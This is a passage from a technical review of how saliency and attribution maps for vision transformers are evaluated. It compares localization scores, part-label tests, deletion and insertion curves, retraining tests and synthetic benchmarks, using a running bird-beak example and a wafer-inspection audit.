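On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box in every image, but only 51% of its energy fell on the object. No method scored above 0.60 against silhouettes on any model. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on this measure on five of the eight models.

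Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the box score greatly overstates how well Grad-CAM localizes. That seems right, but the columns differ in both the region and the part of the map that counts. A map with its peak on the bird and half its energy in the sky would score 1.00 in the pointing game even against an exact silhouette, so the drop from 1.00 to 0.51 doesn't measure the effect of the box alone. The baselines also differ. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM's 0.56 is three times the random baseline, while its 0.93 is only one and a half times.

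Results on one model poorly predicted results on another. The rankings of methods on two models had an average correlation of 0.35. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.97 against boxes on ResNet-50 but scored below a random point on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM also scored below a random point on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less compute, scoring 0.55 against boxes and 0.27 against silhouettes.

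Small differences in the table deserve little weight. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, reports the same box scores for most combinations but gives a sample size of 100 images for the full comparison. A score of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.05 with 100 images and 0.015 with 1,000.

### Why rollout is stable

Attention rollout scored 0.64 against boxes on ViT-B/16, the only model in the benchmark to which it applies. That is close to the 0.61 that a random point scored. But rollout's maps were the most stable of any method, with a max-sensitivity of 0.090, compared with 1.94 for Grad-CAM on the same model. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in a map over a few slightly altered copies of the image.

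Rollout's max-sensitivity may be low because its maps are nearly flat and so have little structure that could change. Their sparseness is 0.126, on a scale that runs from 0 for a flat map towards 1 for a map concentrated in a few places. A completely flat map would have a max-sensitivity of zero on every image.

High sparseness isn't a sign of accuracy either. This kind of measure is based on the Gini coefficient, which is $1-k/196$ when $k$ of 196 patches share the whole score equally. That gives 0.80 for the silhouette map, 0.90 for the edge map and 0.98 for the beak map. A map that split the score equally among any four patches of sky would also get 0.98.

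### Larger models

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tests whether larger models have better-localized maps. It compares 11 models, including ViT-B/16 and the three-and-a-half times larger ViT-L/16, using five attribution methods on photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. The largest model of a family scored best in only 11 of 90 statistical comparisons across model sizes. A smaller model matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference.

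Rank accuracy, one of their two measures, is the share of the K top-scoring pixels that fall inside the reference mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. A random map's expected score is again the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The table gives the range across the five methods.

| Images | Average mask area | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 31.3–35.0% | 31.5–32.8% |
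| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 19.5–30.2% | 20.3–29.0% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.9–2.6% | 1.6–2.3% |

The first and last rows are both close to chance, although the last looks far worse. On the transformers, every method with signed scores also stayed at about the chance level of 0.5 on the second measure, which also checks whether negative scores fall outside the mask. The study therefore gives little reason to expect better maps from a larger transformer, but it compares only two transformers, both pretrained, and most of their maps barely localized.

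A score near chance doesn't prove that a map is wrong. In the running example, the beak map has four bright patches and 192 tied at zero. With ties broken at random, its rank accuracy for the whole bird is about 27%, compared with 20% by chance, even if the model uses only the beak.

### Maps that do not add up to the prediction

A map can also score well on localization when the calculation behind it is wrong. In LRP-type methods, the relevance scores are supposed to add up to the class logit. In the *HiLRP* paper, Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five transformers with components it has no rules for, then compared the sum of the relevance scores with the logit.

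| Model | AttnLRP, pointing game | AttnLRP, sum ÷ logit | HiLRP, pointing game | HiLRP, sum ÷ logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The zeros come from normalization steps. If doubling a step's input leaves its output $f$ unchanged, then $f(tx)=f(x)$ for every positive $t$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ at $t=1$ gives

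$$\sum_j x_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=0$$

so input times gradient sums to zero across that step, whatever the model has learned. Take $f=x_1/(x_1+x_2)$ with inputs 3 and 1. The output is 0.75, but the two scores are 3/16 and −3/16. The map still has a clear peak at the first input, which is all the pointing game needs.

HiLRP treats the denominator as a constant, which gives scores of 0.75 and 0. It sorts a transformer's operations into four types (linear maps, products of two activations, normalizations, and rearrangements) and assigns each a rule meant to preserve the total. The pixel scores still sum to only 13% to 77% of the logit, mainly because a setting that reduces noise in the maps also changes the sum. Even a map that preserves the total can be inaccurate, as it would be if the logit were divided equally among all pixels.

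### What a silhouette score rewards

Scoring against an exact silhouette instead of a box removes credit for the background in the box's corners, but scoring inside the bird stays the same. In the running example, the silhouette and edge maps both score a perfect 1.0 on the object, though each has only 0.10 of its energy on the beak. They differ in their boundary shares, which are 0.5 for the silhouette map and 1.0 for the edge map. A new method that raises the silhouette score from 0.56 to 0.80 may simply be better at filling in the bird.

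Measures of overlap also give a map a lower score if it marks only part of the object. After thresholding, the overlap with the bird is 1.0 for the silhouette map, 0.5 for the edge map and 0.1 for the beak map. Many papers treat coverage as the aim. *Token Transformation Matters* (2024) says that a reliable explanation should be "object-centric" and ranks maps of DeiT by their overlap with object masks. Its own method reaches 64.2% and rollout 39.4%. *Learning Hierarchical Image Segmentation For Recognition and By Recognition* (2022) cites as an advantage that its model's attention covers a whole sheep, while a standard transformer's covers only part of it. On ImageNet, Su and Luo report the highest overlap for BiCAM, 0.54. Its maps covered 93% of the object on average, but they were less precise than AGCAM's because they spread more broadly.

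Overlap with the object is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on the object. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background and compared the loss of accuracy. The models, which included ViT, DeiT and CLIP, differed widely in which noise reduced accuracy more, but the average overlap between their Grad-CAM maps and the objects was similar. For birds, several models were often more sensitive to noise in the background, so a map that marks a branch can be accurate and still get a low overlap score.

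### Controls for a part score

A map can also be scored against the beak instead of the whole bird, but this needs a stricter baseline than the beak's share of the image. Let $|P|$ and $|O|$ be the areas of the part and the object in patches. A uniform map puts $|P|/196$ of its energy on the part, while a silhouette map, which spreads its energy evenly over the object, puts $|P|/|O|$ there. For the beak, these are 2% and 10%. A map with 25% of its energy on the beak has about 12 times as much there as a uniform map, but only 2.5 times as much as a silhouette map.

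Since subjects tend to be centred, a centre-weighted map is also a useful control. The *HiLRP* paper tested a Gaussian blob fixed at the centre of the image, regardless of its content. The blob beat every attribution method on two whole-object measures, average precision and overlap. In the running example, if the bird is roughly centred, a blob with a standard deviation of 3.5 patches puts about 44% of its energy on the bird and 5% on the beak.

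Dividing out the object removes most of these differences:

$$C=\frac{E(P)/E(O)}{|P|/|O|}$$

This ratio, the part's concentration, compares the part's share of the object's score with its share of the object's area.

| Map | Energy on the bird | Energy on the beak | Concentration on the beak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 2% | 1.0 |
| Centre-weighted | 44% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Silhouette | 100% | 10% | 1.0 |
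| Edge | 100% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Part | 100% | 100% | 10 |

The edge map scores 1.0 here only because the beak happens to have the same share of the boundary as of the area. If all four beak patches lay on the boundary, the edge map would put 4/20 of its energy on the beak and reach a concentration of 2. Thin parts such as beaks, tails and legs often have a larger share of the outline than of the area. A part score therefore needs an edge detector's output on the same photograph as a separate control, and the attribution map has to score higher than all four controls, not just the uniform one.

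### Parts smaller than the patch grid

Even a perfect map can't get a perfect part score on a 14 by 14 grid. Suppose the map gives 1 to a block of $w$ by $h$ patches and 0 elsewhere. After bilinear enlargement, the share of its energy that stays inside the block is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{4w}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{1}{4h}\Big)$$

This figure is 92% for a six-by-seven block the size of the bird, 77% for the two-by-two beak, and 56% for a part that fills a single patch. On the seven-by-seven grid at the end of Swin, the beak would be one cell.

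Real parts also rarely line up with the grid. If the 32-pixel beak is shifted by half a patch in both directions, it touches nine patches, and a map that marks all nine equally puts only 44% of its energy on the beak. Weighting each patch by how much of it the beak covers raises this to 56%, without any enlargement. Averaging the part's own mask over the patches and scoring the result gives a practical ceiling. Without it, a map can seem to favour a dog's body over its ears merely because the body is larger.

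### Maps scored against part labels

Tests of this kind mostly use two sets of labelled photographs. PartImageNet labels 40 kinds of part across 11 groups of objects, such as a dog's head, body, feet and tail. CUB, which covers 200 bird species and was used to test HiT, marks up to 15 points on each bird.

In *Inpainting the Gaps*, Badisa and Channappayya (2024) summed each map's scores within each labelled part in PartImageNet. They then replaced one part at a time with plausible background and recorded how much the model's output fell. The table shows their results converted to the average rank correlation between a part's summed score and the fall in output, where 0 means no relation.

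| Model | Class activation map | Rollout | Best of eight maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ViT-Large | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| DINO | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

All the correlations are positive, so the maps contain information about the parts' effects. But rollout, which ignores the class, came within 0.03 of the best map on ViT-Base. Part size may explain much of the correlation, because a larger part gets a larger sum even under a plain silhouette map, and removing it takes away more of the animal. The comparison includes no silhouette map, so it can't show how much the attribution methods add.

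On CUB, *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) tested a model with 12 attention maps, each named after a part of the bird. The maps pointed to the right part 8.0% of the time without training on the labelled points and 70.4% of the time with it. In one example without this training, the "wing" map spread over most of the body, and the "tail" and "belly" maps drifted towards the head. The "beak" and "eye" maps were already close to their targets because the head stands out anyway, so checking only the beak would have made the maps seem to work.

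Different part scores can also rank methods differently. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) reports two part-aware scores on PartImageNet for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B. A class activation map beat an LRP variant by 0.070 to 0.041 on one score and lost by 0.053 to 0.060 on the other. Results on PartImageNet are also not always specific to parts. In *Teaching Matters* (2022), attention overlap followed nearly the same pattern on PartImageNet as on COCO, which labels whole objects.

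### Why a part label is not proof of use

A part label marks where people see a beak but doesn't record what the model took from that region. By the later layers, a beak patch's token may hold information from the whole bird. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how this affects five transformer classifiers that explain a prediction by crediting evidence to parts. On CUB, the classifier whose parts matched the same anatomy most consistently across photographs still reported 86% of a part's evidence after the part's pixels had been replaced by a plain colour, so most of the credited evidence came from elsewhere.

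The same classifier's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 56.6% when each part passed through the model without the other patches. Tomczyk and colleagues then built a classifier that always processes parts separately, apart from explicit terms for pairs of parts. The evidence it credited to each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, compared with at most 0.34 for the five others. On CUB, this classifier was 0.7 points less accurate than the same model with full attention. Two models can therefore have equally sensible labels even if the labelled pixels matter much more to one model than to the other.

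Labels can come closer to class evidence if they are chosen for the classes being compared. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) uses CUB's 312 attributes, such as bill shape and wing colour, to find the parts on which two species differ. For the fish crow and Brandt's cormorant, these are the head and the wing. The study scores maps against the differing parts for 191 pairs of species. This suits a contrastive target, but the model may not use the differences people have listed, and may instead tell these two birds apart by the water behind the cormorant.

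Part labels may also be coarser than the claim they are used to test. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) merges CUB's 15 points into seven regions: back, belly, breast, head, leg, tail and wing. A map could score perfectly on "head" even if it marked the crown and throat but missed the beak.

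## Testing maps by removing and inserting patches

Removing the beak from a photograph and recomputing the class score tests whether the model relies on the beak, which a part label can't show. Deletion and insertion tests extend this to every patch by removing or inserting patches in the order of a map's scores.

### Deletion and insertion curves

For a ViT-B/16, a deletion test has four steps:

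1. Rank the 196 patches by score, highest first.
2. Cover the top patch with a fill, such as plain grey, and record the probability of the target class.
3. Cover the next patch as well, and continue until nothing of the photograph is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of patches covered and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from an image that is all fill and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is good.

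Some papers cover the lowest-scoring patches first, as Wróbel and colleagues did for DAVE. This is the insertion test run backwards, since both keep the highest-scoring patches visible, and a larger area again indicates a better map. A random order is still random when reversed, so its expected area is the same for insertion and deletion. Insertion area minus deletion area is therefore zero on average for a random order, whatever the model, which makes the difference easier to interpret than either area alone.

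### How a silhouette map passes

Removing a bird from an image lowers the model's score for its species, whichever part of the bird the model relied on. A map that ranks every bird patch above every sky patch will therefore do well on a removal test, even if it orders the bird patches at random.

To see how large the effect is in the running example, suppose the class score starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the evidence removed. One model takes all its evidence from the four beak patches, while another takes it equally from all 40 bird patches. The table gives the expected deletion area for each map, with ties broken at random. In the last two columns, the test removes only bird patches.

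| Map | All patches, beak model | All patches, whole-bird model | Bird patches only, beak model | Bird patches only, whole-bird model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Silhouette | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Edge | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Part | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the ordinary test, the silhouette map scores 0.10 for both models, far better than the random order, so its good score doesn't show whether a model relies on the beak. When the test is confined to the bird, the silhouette map falls to chance, and only the beak map on the beak model still does well.

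As with the part score, the edge map scores at chance only because just two of the four beak patches lie on the boundary. If all four did, the edge map would get 0.25 on the beak model and would appear to locate the beak. Confining the test to the object therefore controls for global saliency but not for edge responses.

### Comparing equally large removals

A more direct test of a part compares three removals, restoring the photograph after each one:

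1. Remove the highlighted part and record how far the target falls.
2. Remove a part of the same size that the map did not highlight.
3. Remove an equally large stretch of outline somewhere else on the object.

For the beak, the target should be the difference between the logits of the two related species. The table shows the expected drops for three models, again with a total of 1. The unhighlighted part has two boundary patches, like the beak, and the stretch of outline has four.

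| Where the model's evidence lies | Beak removed | Other part removed | Outline removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the beak | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly over the bird | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Evenly along the outline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All three models show a drop when the beak is removed, so this drop has to be clearly larger than the drop from either control. Repeating the controls at several places is safer, because any single control might cover something else the model uses.

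A separate pair of edits can show whether the model relies on outline or texture. The first fills the bird with its own average colour, leaving its outline and the background unchanged. The second replaces the bird with an oval of the same area cut from its plumage. If the score stays high for the flat bird but drops for the oval, the outline matters more than the plumage. If the score drops sharply for the flat bird but a new map stays equally bright along its outline, the map is highlighting an edge that no longer supports the prediction. A drop on both images may mean only that they are too unlike the model's training images.

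Only some of these steps come from published studies. Deletion curves are standard. Hesse and colleagues removed labelled parts one at a time, as did Badisa and Channappayya. Adebayo and colleagues reduced a photograph to its edges to see whether the maps changed. The deletion test confined to the object, the matched removals and the plumage oval follow from the argument here and have no published results.

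### What goes in place of a patch

The outcome of a removal test also depends on what replaces the removed patches. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues) scored 11 attribution methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with four fills: the mean colour, black, random values and a blurred copy of the photograph. The table gives some of the results for ViT-Base. Black and random fills gave similar results to the mean colour.

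| Method | Insertion, mean colour | Insertion, blur | Deletion, mean colour | Deletion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Input Sampling | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Attention rollout | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

(RISE covers random regions of the image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the class probability.)

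Integrated gradients had the worst insertion score of the 11 methods when missing pixels were filled with the mean colour, and the best when they were blurred. It had the best deletion score with every fill. On a photograph of a jacamar, a long-billed bird, deletion guided by its map had removed pixels all over the image after 50 of the 224 steps, and a person could still see the bird. Deletion guided by Transformer Input Sampling had covered the bird by then. A low area under the deletion curve may come from removing the right evidence or from scattered gaps that disrupt the model.

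Rollout's two areas differ by only 0.02 with the mean colour, and on DeiT the difference was −0.04. Both values are close to the zero expected from a random order, so on these photographs rollout scored lower than a good silhouette would.

Each way of filling a removed patch changes the image differently. A grey square over the beak adds four sharp edges and may resemble evidence for another class. In that case, the softmax lowers the target's probability even if the target's logit stays the same. Blur adds fewer edges but leaves a smudge with the beak's colour and position. Badisa and Channappayya painted in plausible background, which looks more natural but depends on what the painting model generates.

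A transformer offers another option, because it accepts any number of tokens. To make their maps, Englebert and colleagues add the position vectors, drop half the 196 tokens before the first layer, and run the model on the other 98. They do this for 1,024 different subsets. If $M_{ij}$ is 1 when subset $j$ contains patch $i$, and $w_j$ is the class probability for that subset, the map is

$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j w_jM_{ij}}{\sum_j M_{ij}}$$

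which is the average probability when patch $i$ was present. No fill enters the calculation, and the same trick would work for the three matched removals. It does not carry over directly to Swin, whose layers need the complete grid. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so dropping exactly the 40 bird tokens leaves a gap in the shape of a bird, and the model could in principle respond to that gap.

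### Retraining after removal

If altered images are unfamiliar to the model, one can also train a new model on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The test removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means a better map.

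The benchmark compared gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation with a random ranking and a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector), two controls that don't use a model. It removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels. On every dataset and at every level, the three methods did worse than the random ranking and no better than the Sobel filter. The gap with the random ranking was widest at 90%. The same methods had appeared to work when the model was not retrained.

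ROAR is also flawed because the retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If the map always selects exactly the bird's pixels for removal, the model can still recognize the bird from the outline of the hole.

Smooth maps also score better on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its own pixel-level method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but smoothing the maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) checked this on convolutional networks across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. Max-pooling the maps (replacing each score with the highest one nearby) improved the result in 74 of the 81 comparisons, and blurring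 them improved it in 76. Neither operation can add information about the model. Smoothing probably helps because it makes the test remove connected regions, whose content the new model cannot guess from neighbouring pixels. Patch-level maps are already coarse, so they would have the same advantage over pixel-level ones.

Retraining makes it harder to test a claim that the original model relied on a particular part. Suppose the beak and the wing each identify the species, and the original model used only the beak. A new model trained on birds without beaks would learn to use the wing and remain accurate, so ROAR would give a low score to a map that was right about the original model.

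### Tests with a known answer

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) trained convolutional networks on seven tasks designed so that the model's reasoning would be known in advance. The images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain up to three white objects on black: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Their framework, SMERF, controls which objects determine the label. In one simple task, the label is 1 whenever the large box is present. In a more complex one, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter otherwise. The researchers confirmed that each network followed its rule by testing it on images that differ in a single object.

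They then measured the share of each map's score that fell on the objects that mattered, and counted more than half as a success. Their baselines were random scores and an edge detector. In the two simple tasks, most methods succeeded on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. In the five complex tasks, average scores mostly fell below one half. Only one method, a version of LRP, succeeded on every type of image in a complex task, and it did so only in the task where both boxes had to be present.

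Integrated gradients, one of the best methods overall, highlighted nearly every object in the image under every rule. This is probably because the method multiplies by the input, so black background pixels, which have the value zero, get zero attribution. Using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds removed this advantage, and every method's worst result was then far below one half, even in the simple tasks.

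The hardest images for one of the complex rules contained the large box and the letter B but no small box. The large box made the letter irrelevant, yet most methods marked the letter more strongly than the box. The label was 0 because the small box was missing, and a heatmap of visible pixels cannot mark a missing object. The same problem can arise with birds if a model identifies a species partly by the lack of a crest.

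Unlike SMERF, the FunnyBirds tests included transformers. Hesse and colleagues generated 50,000 training images and 500 test images of birds. Since a computer draws each bird, it can leave out any of the five parts and draw the background behind it, so nothing has to be filled in. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never produces another valid species. The correct answer for each part is the measured drop in the score when that part is missing.

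Five parts can be ranked in 120 ways, so a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of being entirely correct on one image. As on PartImageNet, a silhouette map could beat chance through part size alone, but dividing each part's summed score by its area removes that advantage.

### Redundant parts

A model may use a part even if removing it barely lowers the score. Suppose a model recognises the species if it detects either the beak or the wing pattern. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Single removals would therefore suggest that neither part matters. Insertion would suggest that both do, because adding either part to an empty image restores the full score. Removing parts in pairs is therefore worthwhile when single removals cause no drop.

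Probabilities can also change very little when the model loses much of the evidence it relies on. If the model is choosing between two species whose logits differ by 8, the favoured one has a probability of 99.97%. Removing half of the evidence for that species reduces the difference to 4 but lowers the probability only to 98.2%. This is another reason to use the logit difference as the target.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, built a method around this distinction. A pixel can have a large gradient even though other pixels contain the same information. Their method, SEAMS, instead searches for a small set of pixels that is sufficient to preserve a chosen output $g$. It learns a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and builds a composite image:

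$$\tilde x=M\odot x+M'\odot x_{\text{distorted}}+N\odot x_{\text{blurred}},\qquad M+M'+N=1$$

Where $M$ is 1, the composite shows the original photograph $x$. Elsewhere it shows a mixture of two altered copies of the same photograph, one strongly distorted and one heavily blurred. The search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(\tilde x)-g(x)\rVert^2+2\alpha$$

where the average is over random crops, flips and colour changes of the composite, and $\alpha$ limits how much the mask may keep. In practice, most mask values end up near 0 or 1.

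Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with other methods on ViT-B/16. They covered the lowest-scoring pixels first and measured the area under the curve. They also kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD, which estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise to avoid retraining.

| Method | Lowest-first deletion, area | Class probability with the top 10% kept |
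|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2% |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 56.4% |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 26.0% |
| AttnLRP | 54.8 | 54.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 51.0% |

LeGrad beats AttnLRP in the deletion test but has less than half its score when only 10% of pixels remain. A silhouette map would behave similarly, because it ranks the object above the background but doesn't show which parts of the object to keep when the whole object no longer fits in the remaining pixels. LeGrad's results on image grids also suggested global saliency. It is therefore useful to report the score at a small, fixed number of remaining pixels alongside the full curve, although an object mask is still needed to know how much of the object those pixels can cover.

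The 10% score is also biased. When Trędowicz and colleagues cut the search from 500 steps to 50, SEAMS's score rose from 73.1% to 79.6%. They explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels and leaves more of the 10% unordered.

SEAMS also gives the clearest example of insertion and deletion scores that hardly depend on the class. On the smaller ViT-S/16, masks that preserved the class probability scored 0.822 on insertion and 0.257 on deletion. Masks that preserved the class token's final vector, with no class chosen, scored 0.814 and 0.267. The second set tended to mark the whole object. A reader could not tell a class-specific explanation from an object-level one from these scores alone.

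The pixels sufficient for a classification can differ between models. Repeating the search on the same ViT-S/16 gave masks with an average overlap of 0.62, but its masks overlapped by only 0.13 with those of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. A sufficient region therefore shows which pixels are enough for one model, not for classifiers in general. Repeatability also does not show that the region is the only sufficient one, since the search may keep finding the same one of several.

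Trędowicz and colleagues warn that a mask is sufficient only together with the composite image. This matters for claims about parts, because if SEAMS keeps only the beak, a blurred bird still surrounds it, and the model may need both. Placing the beak on a plain background would test whether it is enough alone, but the image would again be unfamiliar to the model.

### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness correlation replaces the fixed order with random sets of pixels. For each set $S$, one adds up the map's scores and measures how far the target falls when those pixels are covered. The result is the correlation between the two over many sets:

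$$\mathrm{FC}=\mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}s_i,\;\;y(x)-y(x\text{ without }S)\Big)$$

Nishankar and colleagues applied it in their benchmark, with 20 sets of 224 pixels per image. All the averages were between −0.072 and +0.085. A Friedman test, which compares rankings across the models, found no significant difference among the 11 methods that run on all eight models ($p=0.57$). The methods did differ clearly on the pointing game, max-sensitivity and sparseness.

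The settings may explain much of this. With 20 sets, correlations between unrelated quantities have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}\approx0.23$, so chance alone would produce the spread of 0.22 to 0.25 that the benchmark found between images. Each set also has only 224 scattered pixels, or about one per patch. Covering them hardly changes any patch, and each patch-level map gives nearly the same sum for every set. Covering whole patches would suit such maps better.

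Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings. The result shows only that this version of the test can't rank the methods, not that they are equally faithful. A related measure, faithfulness estimate, covers 448 pixels at a time in order of score. It came closer to separating the methods ($p=0.011$, or 0.055 after correcting for five tests), but Grad-CAM's value changed from +0.229 on ResNet-50 to −0.093 on the transformer MaxViT-S.

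### Hot spots at the edge of a wafer

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* shows these problems in practice. It tested classifiers that sort silicon wafers into nine classes by the pattern of faulty chips. Each image is a round map with three values: background, working chip and faulty chip. The audit used attention rollout to explain one of the models, a small vision transformer with 256 patches.

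The rollout maps often highlighted the defect, such as a cluster at the centre of the wafer. For most classes, they also repeatedly showed hot spots near the wafer's circular edge. The audit suggests that these hot spots reflect the transition between background and wafer rather than evidence for the class. Without the audit, an engineer might conclude that the classifier had found a fault at the edge.

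The rollout maps scored well on the deletion test. With removed pixels set to zero, the background value, rollout's area under the deletion curve was 0.221, compared with 0.480 for a random order and 0.492 for Grad-CAM on the same transformer. RISE did better, at 0.093. Covering only the top 10% of pixels lowered the class probability by 0.49 on average.

With a blurred fill, rollout's area rose to 0.693, and the transformer went from the best of four models to the second worst. The audit suggests that blurring a compact cluster of faulty chips leaves part of it visible. It reports no result for a random order with the blurred fill, so it is unclear whether 0.693 is better than chance.

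Neither version tests the edge hot spots separately. On wafers with a central defect, rollout had its best area, 0.073, but the test covers the central cluster and the edge hot spots in one sequence, so the central cluster alone could account for the fall. On wafers with a ring of faults around the rim, rollout reached 0.094, but there the defect is at the edge. A good average score is therefore no reason to trust a hot spot at the edge of any particular wafer.

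Matched removals would work well on wafers with a central defect. One could cover only the edge hot spots, then the same number of edge patches that rollout did not mark, and then the same number of central patches. If the hot spots are only a response to the wafer's outline, covering them should affect the model's output no more than covering the other edge patches, and much less than covering the centre.

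Zero is a poor fill for this comparison because background pixels at the rim are already zero, so setting the chips next to them to zero cuts a notch into the outline. In wafer maps, changing the faulty chips in a patch to working chips is better because it removes the defect, leaves the outline intact and produces an image that could come from a real wafer.
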